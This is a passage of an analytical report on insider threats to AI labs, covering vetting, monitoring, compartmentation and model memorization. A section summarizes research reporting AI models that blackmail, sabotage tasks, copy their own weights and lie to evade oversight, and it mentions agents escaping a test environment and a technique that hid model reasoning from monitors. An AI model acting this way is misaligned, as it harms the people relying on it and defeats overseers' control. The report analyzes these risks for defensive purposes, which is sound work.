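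Counting only the people who are caught can make some kinds of loss look more common than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators catch 80% of people who leak to the press and 20% of those who spy for a foreign state. If they caught eight leakers and two spies, leaking would look four times as common as spying, even though there were about ten of each. The same problem applies to AI models, since a government that stole weights could run them in its own data centers for years without anyone outside noticing.

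Reporting rules also bias comparisons between companies. Cleared contractors must tell the government about suspected espionage, and defense contractors must report within 72 hours any cyberattack that affects sensitive data. A company with no government contracts has fewer such duties and a commercial reason not to disclose losses. Defense contractors could therefore appear to lose more secrets than AI labs even if their security were better.

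The number of cleared people who never leak is also large. If one in 100,000 of the roughly 3.7 million people eligible for access stole secrets each year, there would be about 37 thieves a year. That would be enough to keep failures in the news, even though 99.999% of cleared people had stolen nothing that year. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would expect one thief every 20 years. The true rate is unknown, and it could be higher at a lab, where each employee may be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

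Millions of loyal cleared workers do not prove that clearances work, because most people without clearances never steal from their employers either. Measuring the effect of vetting would require comparing similar people with similar access, some vetted deeply and some not. Court records do not allow that comparison because they leave out the applicants whom investigators turned away.

The cases are better evidence about where protection fails once someone is inside. Snowden, Lemma and Perez-Lugones had broad access because they looked after computers, not because their work involved the contents of the files. Winner could open a report that she did not need, and Williams could copy code without a second person's approval. All five had legitimate access to the systems involved, so a deeper check before hiring would have helped only if it had predicted what they would do later. Perez-Lugones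 had held a Top Secret clearance for about 30 years before the alleged leaks.

These weaknesses would carry over to a lab regardless of how often people exploit them. Engineers who maintain a lab's computing clusters may be able to read weights they never use, and its managers may oversee inquiries into leaks from their own teams. A lab can fix both problems without a facility clearance.

The largest losses to foreign governments that officials have described, including the Navy contractor's files and OPM's records, came from unclassified networks. Martin's hoard was larger in bytes than the Navy theft, but there is no public evidence that a foreign government received it. Unclassified networks may account for the largest known losses partly because classified networks are harder to hack and partly because governments seldom announce breaches of them. Either way, a lab's commercial weights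 sit on unclassified networks, so the most relevant contractors are those that held sensitive data under weaker rules than apply to classified data, and often failed to follow them.

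## What insider-threat programs detect and miss

The government responds to the risk of thefts like Snowden's with insider-threat programs, which combine computer monitoring, training and reports from colleagues for as long as someone has access. These programs collect good evidence against people already under suspicion but are much worse at identifying a disloyal employee whom nobody suspects. An AI lab that copied them would have less information than the government does.

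### What companies must do

In October 2011, after WikiLeaks published large numbers of secret military and diplomatic files, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs. The White House credited the design to a committee formed after that leak. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) requires each agency with classified networks to put a senior official in charge, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also covers contractors who use those networks. Agencies may not use the programs to catch people who make disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

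The NISPOM rule gives cleared companies similar duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, each company's insider-threat official must gather and combine information that could point to a threat. A quarrel with a manager, a strange login and an unreported trip abroad may each look innocent to the department that knows about it, so someone has to see them together.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* also obliges the company to report unfavorable information about any cleared employee to the government, even after the employee has left, though it may not report mere rumor. The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage and track employees who break security rules so that it can spot patterns.

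Employers have worried that the people they report will sue them. National Law Review's *Insider Threat Programs* predicted litigation when the duties were new. The rule cites a 1967 court decision under which a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a report the government requires. This offers some protection, but not against other claims, such as discrimination.

Cleared employees take insider-threat training before they first get access to classified information and again every year. They learn how foreign intelligence services recruit people and which behavior to report. Companies must also monitor what users do on classified systems. According to the eCFR, the monitoring can be automated or manual, and its results can be used as evidence against the user in a criminal case.

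DCSA defined insider threats narrowly when it introduced these duties. Under its guidance letter to contractors, *ISL 2016-02* (2016), harm to a company's own information counts only if it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. The program might therefore not cover an employee who copied commercial model weights.

Inspectors check whether a company meets the minimum requirements, according to DCSA's *Insider Threat*, and the agency has been developing a way to judge how mature each program is. A company can meet the minimum by appointing an official, writing a plan and completing training, but these steps don't show that its program would catch an insider.

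### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Government adjudicators weigh a cleared person's record against 13 guidelines. Three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven cover sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. The last three cover outside activities, the use of information technology and the handling of protected information. In most cases, no single problem automatically decides the outcome, because adjudicators judge the person as a whole.

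Until recently the government reinvestigated clearance holders about every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Someone could go bankrupt or face arrest soon after one investigation and keep access for years before the next. Continuous vetting replaces this cycle with automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records. When a check produces an alert, officials confirm that it concerns the right person and decide whether to investigate further.

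The government has enrolled its entire national security workforce in continuous vetting, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), but a fully enrolled workforce can still contain spies. The GAO found in 2017 that ODNI had not set performance measures for the system's forerunner. To judge whether continuous vetting works, Congress would need to know how many alerts led to a lost clearance and how many known thieves had set off an alert beforehand.

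Automated vetting should be good at finding debts and arrests, because they leave records. A change of political loyalty leaves none until the person acts on it, and the same is true of a secret friendship with a foreign agent or of reading files unrelated to one's job. Automated vetting therefore covers some of the 13 guidelines well and others hardly at all.

### What the warning signs are worth

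Many insiders behave oddly before they act. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that 80% of the culprits had already worried colleagues or supervisors. The federal security catalog that the SL5 draft builds on, as reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, also cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behavior and conflicts at work often come before some types of insider crime. The FBI's list of warning signs includes taking confidential material home and logging in remotely at odd hours.

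Such findings are weaker than they look, because the researchers studied only people who had committed a crime. Even if most saboteurs were disgruntled, almost no disgruntled employees become saboteurs. Saboteurs also tend to be angrier and easier to notice than spies, who have good reason to seem content.

Official claims that the programs work mostly lack evidence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) states that mature programs are better placed to deter and detect insiders, which is plausible but hard to test. GAO looked at six parts of the Defense Department in 2015 and found that all six had begun to put the minimum standards in place. However, the department had not documented what its programs could do, although the law required it to.

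The best evidence that monitoring works comes from cases like Winner's and Lemma's, in which a leak had already given someone a reason to search the logs.

### Jack Teixeira and the people who noticed

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until the FBI arrested him in April 2023, he shared classified intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with online friends on the chat service Discord. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

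At least three of Teixeira's supervisors knew of up to four incidents between July 2022 and January 2023 that they should have reported in full, according to CBS News. In the fall of 2022, someone saw him copying from a classified document onto a Post-it note. A colleague confronted him, but nobody verified that he had shredded the note, and nobody reported the incident to security officers, as WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) recounts. Security officials heard nothing until January 2023, and then received only a partial account.

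Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the inspector general's finding that a few people who understood the pattern of Teixeira's behavior intentionally withheld details because they feared security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that proper reporting would have ended the leaks several months earlier. There was no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was posting secrets online.

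The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* also lists causes beyond one group of colleagues: members of the unit confused having an account on a classified system with having a need to know what was on it, night shifts had too little supervision, and commanders had not properly inspected their own areas. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, and the Air Force took the intelligence group off its mission.

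The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared personnel in continuous vetting by October 2021, so automated checks presumably covered Teixeira throughout. Those checks could not detect the Post-it note, but his coworkers could see it, and the program failed because they did not report what they saw. A lab with excellent monitoring software could have the same problem, especially if employees thought a report would ruin a talented colleague's career over a misunderstanding.

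### Nathan Laatsch and the limits of monitoring

In May 2025, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a suspected insider threat who worked in the insider threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of foreign military intelligence. He was a computer specialist and held a Top Secret clearance.

According to the charges, the FBI learned that March that someone who disagreed with the Trump administration's values had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. An FBI agent replied, posing as an official of that country. Laatsch then spent about three days at his desk copying classified information by hand onto a notepad, and left a thumb drive with typed-up versions in a Virginia park for the agent to collect. He later asked for citizenship of that country.

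A tip exposed Laatsch, not his own agency's monitoring. He probably knew what the software recorded, and it doesn't log handwritten notes. Every insider-threat program has staff who know its blind spots, so someone outside the program has to monitor them.

But the notepad also shows that monitoring has some effect on people it does not catch. Snowden carried off files in bulk, while Laatsch had to copy secrets one page at a time. A thief can copy a paragraph of intelligence or the main idea behind a new training method by hand, but not hundreds of billions of model weights.

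### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose 3 of a lab's 3,000 employees are disloyal, and a test catches 80% of disloyal employees and wrongly flags 2% of loyal ones. On average, it flags 2.4 disloyal employees and about 60 loyal ones, so a flagged employee is still about 96% likely to be loyal.

The test would also miss at least one of the three disloyal employees about half the time, because its chance of catching all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. These figures are invented and probably generous to the test.

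A second, equally accurate test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. About three employees would fail both tests, roughly two of them disloyal, but this would catch only 64% of disloyal employees. Real tests rarely fail independently. An employee with family in China might trigger a check on foreign contacts and another on foreign travel for the same innocent reason.

Monitoring works better when it concentrates on fewer people. Suppose that only 100 of the 3,000 employees can access the weights, and that one of the three disloyal employees is among them because spies try to recruit people with valuable access. The same test would then produce about three flags, each with a nearly 30% chance of being correct. Restricting access therefore makes monitoring more accurate and also limits what a thief can reach.

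The original test is still useful because a small team can look carefully at 62 people but not at 3,000. The flags become harmful only if managers treat them as accusations, which would wrong about 60 loyal employees and teach everyone else to keep quiet, as Teixeira's colleagues did.

Some measures do not depend on identifying the disloyal person. If two randomly chosen employees must approve every copy of the weights, the chance that both are among the three disloyal ones is less than one in a million. In practice the risk is higher, because a thief may recruit a friend or trick an honest colleague into approving. The SL5 draft therefore requires at least one custodian of the weights to take part in each operation that needs two approvals, and suggests splitting cryptographic keys so that neither person can act alone. The federal guidance behind it suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion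 harder.

### What a private lab may ask and watch

An American company may generally monitor its own computers if it tells employees first. A lab needs no government contract to log who opens which file, block portable drives and review unusual downloads. The government does not monitor all of its own networks this way. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* notes that the government's unclassified networks have no directive equivalent to the one for classified networks.

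A lab has much less freedom to ask about a person's life. Several of the 13 guidelines cover matters that are largely off-limits to private employers by law. Federal disability law bars questions about mental health before a job offer and limits them afterward. Rejecting someone because of family abroad could be national-origin discrimination, and California forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Most private employers cannot legally use lie detectors.

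Labs can look into some other subjects. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. Labs can also check criminal records, within limits, and require staff to disclose second jobs. They cannot search the government's terrorism or counterintelligence files, so the government could have a record of an applicant's contact with a known foreign agent that the lab cannot see.

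The SL5 draft is meant to come as close to government vetting as these laws allow. All staff complete a questionnaire, and duties and checks increase with each sensitivity level.

| Sensitivity level | Main duties added | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nondisclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
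| 4 | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval | Interviews with the employee and references |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving | Interviews; intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months |

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, and they also say it is unsettled whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois. California gives employees rights over the personal data a company collects about them, and Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, which secure doors often use. Most leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so this uncertainty is a serious gap in the plan.

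### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom Gekker and colleagues cite as an example of the threat, shows what an uncleared company's monitoring can miss. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

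According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Google's systems did not flag this. He also had a colleague scan his badge at an office entrance while Ding was in China.

Google did receive an alert about a further upload in December 2023. Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The investigator did not look back through the logs. Google later learned that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing investor event as his new company's chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

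A clearance investigation in 2019 might have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. The third level in the SL5 draft would have required him to report foreign contacts and outside work, but he could have lied about both. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him because his files were too small. An independent review of an employee's activity over a year, done after any suspicious upload, would have been cheaper than any of these measures and would have exposed him in early December.

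### AI models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the government should treat AI models with access to classified systems as potential insiders. Their memorandum, written at the testing organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, starts from the official definition, under which an insider has authorized access and uses it to do harm, knowingly or not. Models now have authorized access to classified networks. They can also be misaligned, meaning their goals and actions differ from what their developers or users intended.

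In experiments, models have tried to blackmail people, sabotage tasks, copy their own weights elsewhere and lie to avoid oversight. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behavior in contrived tests does not establish what a model will do in real use. But a model can also leak secrets by mistake, which the official definition of insider threat covers too.

Most insider-threat rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", so nobody has a clear duty to vet or report a model. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would still work if it evaded monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behavior should lead to a model losing its access.

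The rules do have a gap, and filling it would be fairly cheap because agencies already log activity on classified networks. The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. It also describes the government's handling of human insiders as a success, which is hard to accept after the Teixeira and Laatsch cases.

Models are easier to control than people in some ways. An agency can test the same model thousands of times before giving it access, and can record every action it takes. In a ranking by Gekker and colleagues, experts placed detailed permissions for AI agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. Software can enforce such permissions more strictly than an agency can enforce need-to-know rules on people. But a model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, and the threat of prison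 cannot deter it.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. If three of 3,000 employees are disloyal, the other 2,997 can help to stop them, but a hidden flaw in one of 3,000 copies of a model is probably in all of them. Two copies that approve each other's actions are therefore much weaker protection than two people, and an agency would need a human or a differently trained model for a real second check.

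## Whether research can be done in compartments

Compartments reduce the damage a spy can do, even one who is never identified. Research is harder to divide than maintenance or manufacturing, because researchers often can't tell in advance whose results they will need. The historical record suggests that a few hundred scientists can work well if they talk freely to one another inside one tightly secured perimeter. There is much less evidence that dividing them into small compartments would work, and OpenAI loosened its own compartments after staff found them too restrictive.

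### How a compartment works

Each compartment has a list of the people allowed to know its secrets. To add an employee, a manager explains in writing why the job requires access, and a designated official approves or refuses the request. Some programs cap the list, so one person may have to leave before another can join. A security officer then "reads in" the newcomer, explaining what is secret and whom they may discuss it with, and the newcomer signs another nondisclosure agreement. When the job ends, the officer "reads out" the employee by ending their access and reminding them that they must still keep the secrets.

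People on the list discuss the project in rooms that only they can enter, and they keep their files on a separate network or in a protected part of a shared one. A code name unrelated to the subject lets outsiders refer to the project without learning what it is. Before a meeting, the host checks that everyone is on the list. A document that draws on two compartments can go only to people approved for both.

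Every program still needs a few integrators, such as its director and chief engineers, who see the whole and make the parts fit together. They are its weak point, since a spy among them gets everything. A program can also give someone such broad access by accident, as the NSA did when it gave Edward Snowden a system administrator's privileges.

### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, called compartmentation "the very heart of security" in his memoir. He wanted each person to know what the job required and nothing more. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators adjusted the dials of machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines produced. Groves believed the rule also kept scientists to their own tasks.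 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the project, complained that compartmentation slowed the work because people could not combine what they knew.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, got an exception that let the scientists there discuss the whole design with one another. He also held a regular colloquium on the laboratory's problems for its scientific staff. Groves reluctantly accepted this and isolated the laboratory instead. The scientists lived behind a fence on a remote plateau, censors read their mail, and the Army limited their travel and contact with other sites.

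In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from reactors. That August Oppenheimer reorganized the staff around implosion, a largely untried method that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and they tested a bomb less than a year later. Open discussion probably made the change easier, because explosives experts, chemists and theorists had to solve one problem together.

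The stricter rules at Oak Ridge created a serious danger. Staff there did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with much less material than a bomb needs, and they planned to store it in unsafe ways. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a visitor from Los Alamos noticed the problem. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it, with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not answer for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved.

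Los Alamos also lost its most important secret. Klaus Fuchs, who arrived with a group of British scientists in August 1944, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The laboratory's openness let Fuchs learn about work outside his own job, but his job was the theory of implosion, so he would have learned the most important secret even under strict compartmentation. He had previously worked in New York on one method of enriching uranium, and the secrets he passed from there were mainly about that method, which is some evidence that compartmentation between sites worked. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

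The United States therefore built the bomb first but lost the design to Soviet spies. Its lead still lasted four years, partly because the Soviet Union had to build reactors and extract plutonium before it could use the design. A rival AI lab that stole a training method would already have data centers, so it could use the method much sooner.

### The September 11 attacks and the Manning leak

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that secrecy had helped the attackers. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and by March it knew that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on a watch list until August 2001, and the FBI did not find them before they helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission wrote in its 2004 report that need-to-know rules wrongly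 assumed officials could tell in advance who would need a piece of information. It also found that agencies punished people for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, and called for a "need-to-share" culture.

Agencies began to share more. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on the military's network for Secret information, where a very large number of people could read them. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of the cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. The department then cut that network's access to its cables.

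Manning's work did not require cables from most of the world's embassies. But officials could have kept sharing the cables and still prevented most of the loss by limiting how many files one analyst could copy. Such a limit, like a cap on outgoing data, would not protect a research idea that fits on one page.

### A worked example

Suppose that each of a lab's 600 researchers has an independent 0.2% chance of being compromised over some period, meaning that they leak secrets by choice, under pressure or through a hacked account. The chance that none of them is compromised is 0.998^600, or about 30%, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one is. If a project is open to only 100 of these researchers and 20 integrators, the same calculation gives a 21% chance that at least one of those 120 people is compromised.

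| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|
| 600 | 70% |
| 120 | 21% |
| 20 (the integrators) | 4% |

Compartments mainly limit how much one person can give away. The chance that someone who knows everything is compromised falls from 70% in the open lab to 4% in the divided lab. A leak from the lab is no less likely, though, because all 600 researchers still know something.

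The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be compromised, that one person's failure does not affect another's, and that nobody learns anything outside their own project. Each assumption makes compartments look more effective than they are. Colleagues talk over lunch, and a hacker who controls a shared server can read several projects at once. Spies also choose their targets. If foreign agencies concentrated on the 20 integrators and raised the risk for each to 2%, the project's risk would be 45% instead of 21%.

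The conclusion also depends heavily on the 0.2% rate, which is invented. If only one researcher in 100,000 were compromised, the risk for all 600 would be 0.6%, and cutting it to 0.12% would hardly justify slower research. Since the true rate is unknown, a lab has to decide how much speed to give up without knowing how much that will reduce the risk.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed plan for applying compartments to AI research. It covers techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model design or a training recipe. Between 2012 and 2023, such ideas halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen idea that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore worth roughly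 eight months of average progress.

The report describes 44 ways to steal these ideas and five levels of protection, which extend RAND's scale for model weights. A lab could choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. Compartments begin at the second level and become stricter at higher levels.

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

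| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Informal need to know | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader sends a summary |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Code names, separate nondisclosure agreements and software that enforces the boundaries | A member of the other team writes a summary without the secret parts, and the system logs the transfer |
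| 4 | Most operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | An office passes on her request, she never learns who answers it, and the reply comes on a portable drive |

RAND considers the first two levels ordinary good practice and thinks defense contractors and other regulated companies already do much of what the third requires. The fourth would change daily life at a lab. Researchers could log in remotely only from approved fixed locations, would need permission for foreign travel, and would have to disclose relationships that someone might use to coerce them. The company would search researchers as they left secure rooms and review their papers and social media posts.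 They could not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers.

The fifth level bans all remote work on secret ideas and lets researchers discuss them only in approved areas. The company could forbid some travel and might require staff to live on site. Nobody could work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone moving between them might have to wait before starting. Some ideas would be open only to people cleared by a single country. An American lab that applied this rule would exclude many of its foreign researchers from its best work, as a classified project would.

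Twenty experts informed the framework, and they disagreed most about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the loss would be large. Most of the experts specialized in security or espionage, and only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The report is therefore better evidence about how spies could steal ideas than about how much the rules would slow research, which it does not try to measure.

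Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave each lab to decide which ideas to protect, but they describe features that could guide the choice. Small ideas are the hardest to protect, and some of them are among the most valuable, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which someone could explain in casual conversation. Some ideas stay valuable for years and others only for weeks. A lab would gain most by restricting a small idea that few people need and that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. If most of the staff need an idea, or rivals will probably have it within a month, the burden of the paperwork may outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

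AI systems add a problem that Groves did not face. RAND warns that an internal coding assistant with access to much of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Because such an assistant works with every team, a lab that divides its researchers into compartments also has to divide what its models can read.

### What labs have done

OpenAI adopted a form of compartmentation it calls "tenting", according to a Financial Times report summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Only people given access to a project could see its code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff developing the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also required fingerprint scans for some rooms and kept internal systems offline by default to protect its model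 weights. OpenAI sped up these changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected of copying its own.

The first version of the rules was too strict. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that the company later began to let people into the projects they needed without letting them into others. The newspaper also reported that the rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. Its account relies on a few unnamed people and gives no measure of the delay, but it is the most direct public evidence of how compartments hinder work at a frontier lab.

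Tenting resembles the third of RAND's levels on paper, but information has still got out. *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published by the technology news site The Information, described a secret technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model before the company released it. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described them to Axios in November 2026. The debates were about unreleased models, so knowledge of those models was clearly not confined to a small circle.

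Anthropic has disclosed less about how it limits access to research ideas. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some speed for security, but not whether compartments were part of the reason.

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three researchers for handling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the violations included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Governments also enforce compartments by removing people who break the rules, but these three researchers worked on safety and had publicly criticized the race to build more powerful AI.

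### The cost to research speed

Compartments slow research in at least two ways. Every request to another team takes time, and some people never make a request because they do not know that the other team has the answer. The second problem is probably larger and much harder to see. It includes teams repeating each other's failures, because a team that abandons an idea may not be allowed to tell the others that it does not work.

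One way to limit this, as at Los Alamos, is to put everyone who needs to work together on a problem in the same compartment. An AI lab could have one compartment for the few hundred people who train the next model and keep sales staff and most engineers outside it. In the worked example, even a group of 300 would have a 45% chance of including someone compromised, so the lab would be accepting a large risk in return for speed.

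Strict rules can also cause leaks by driving researchers away. Many labs began with scientific cultures that prized openness, and the best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Curi 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). A researcher who leaves for a rival with fewer rules takes years of ideas with them, and RAND lists former employees as one way that ideas leak. Nondisclosure agreements offer limited protection, because researchers still remember which experiments failed.

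### Safety review and internal dissent

Safety reviewers need to see across compartments more than most employees do. The Astra technique made the model reveal less of its reasoning, which researchers read to catch dangerous behavior. To find out why a model has become harder to monitor, they need to know how the company trained it. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, had been doing this kind of work on Astra-class models. If a lab kept such a technique from its safety staff, they would notice that the model was harder to monitor but couldn't find out why, much as the Oak Ridge staff handled uranium without knowing the danger.

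Outside reviewers face the same barrier. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an organization that tests AI models, when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers argue that fear and unclear rules now get in the way of such work. They say they followed the norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to The Information. OpenAI says its investigation found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

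Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The researchers' complaint about unclear rules partly supports formal compartments. With a written access list for each compartment, they would have known what they could share with an outside evaluator, and a lab could put safety staff and named evaluators on every list from the start.

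Formal compartments would still give managers a new power over critics, because an executive who controls the access list could leave a skeptic off it and cite security as the reason. Government compartments have the same weakness, but inspectors general and congressional committees can demand access to many of them, and the law protects some disclosures to those bodies. A private lab has no such overseers unless it invites them or a law imposes them. RAND's second security level, where compartments begin, also includes protection for whistleblowers.

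This matters more if labs stop releasing their strongest models. Mills reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Outside users and independent testers could not discover the faults of a model kept internal, so warnings would have to come from employees. If only a hundred employees knew the model existed, the company would have chosen everyone in a position to criticize the model.

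## What a model retains from the data it is trained on

A model trained on documents from several compartments could undo the separation between them. The risk depends on how the documents reached the model and how much of them the weights retain.

### Three routes into a model

A secret can reach a model in a user's prompt, in a document that software retrieves for it, or in its training data, but only training changes the model's weights. Retrieval works like a prompt, because a search program finds relevant documents and adds their text to the user's question.

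| Route | Where the secret may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Logs and saved conversations | Delete the records |
| Retrieval | The document store, its search index and the logs | Delete the document, its index entries and the records |
| Training | The weights and every copy of them | Usually, retrain the model without the document |

A retrieval system can check a user's permissions before it fetches a document, so two analysts who ask the same question can get different answers. A model's weights have no such check built in, so the Pentagon would need to add one around any model it trained on classified data.

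If a company saves conversations and later trains a model on them, a secret that an employee pasted into a chat can also end up in the weights. A lab that handles classified prompts therefore has to control its logs as strictly as its training data.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes the two because a model can memorize text that nobody has managed to extract. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized a secret.

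Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. A token is a word or part of a word. Shorter matches can be coincidence, since any good model of English will sometimes produce the same five words as a particular book.

A correct answer can come from memory or from general ability. A model may give the value of 2 to the power of 100 because it saw the number in training or because it can do the arithmetic. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) separates the two by measuring compression. If a passage can be encoded in fewer bits with the trained model than with a good general model, the difference is information the trained model retains about that passage.

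### How much fits in the weights

To measure a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models, most with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits of information. No string helped to predict another, so a model could only memorize them. As the number of strings grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

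Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in a different family of small models. These measurements come from models far smaller than frontier models, so applying them to a large model is an extrapolation.

Suppose an agency trains a model with 70 billion weights on 100,000 intelligence reports of 50 kilobytes each. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold about 31 gigabytes. The reports take up 5 gigabytes, and since a strong compressor can shrink English text to less than a fifth of its size, they contain less than 1 gigabyte of information. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the model could hold 7 gigabytes, enough for every report.

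Most of that room is already in use. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so a 70-billion-weight model has room for roughly one bit for every 60 tokens it saw. It can't memorize most of its training data and has to learn general patterns instead. But a full model offers little protection, because further training can overwrite old content with new. The one-bit figure is also an average, and the amount retained varies greatly from one text to another.

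### Whole books in the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this throughout the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

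Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in a large collection of books, but it memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. About 91% of the Harry Potter text was in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries, and 43% was in passages that it would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the share was under 0.4%.

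Cooper and colleagues checked the method by running it on books published after the models were trained. It correctly found almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

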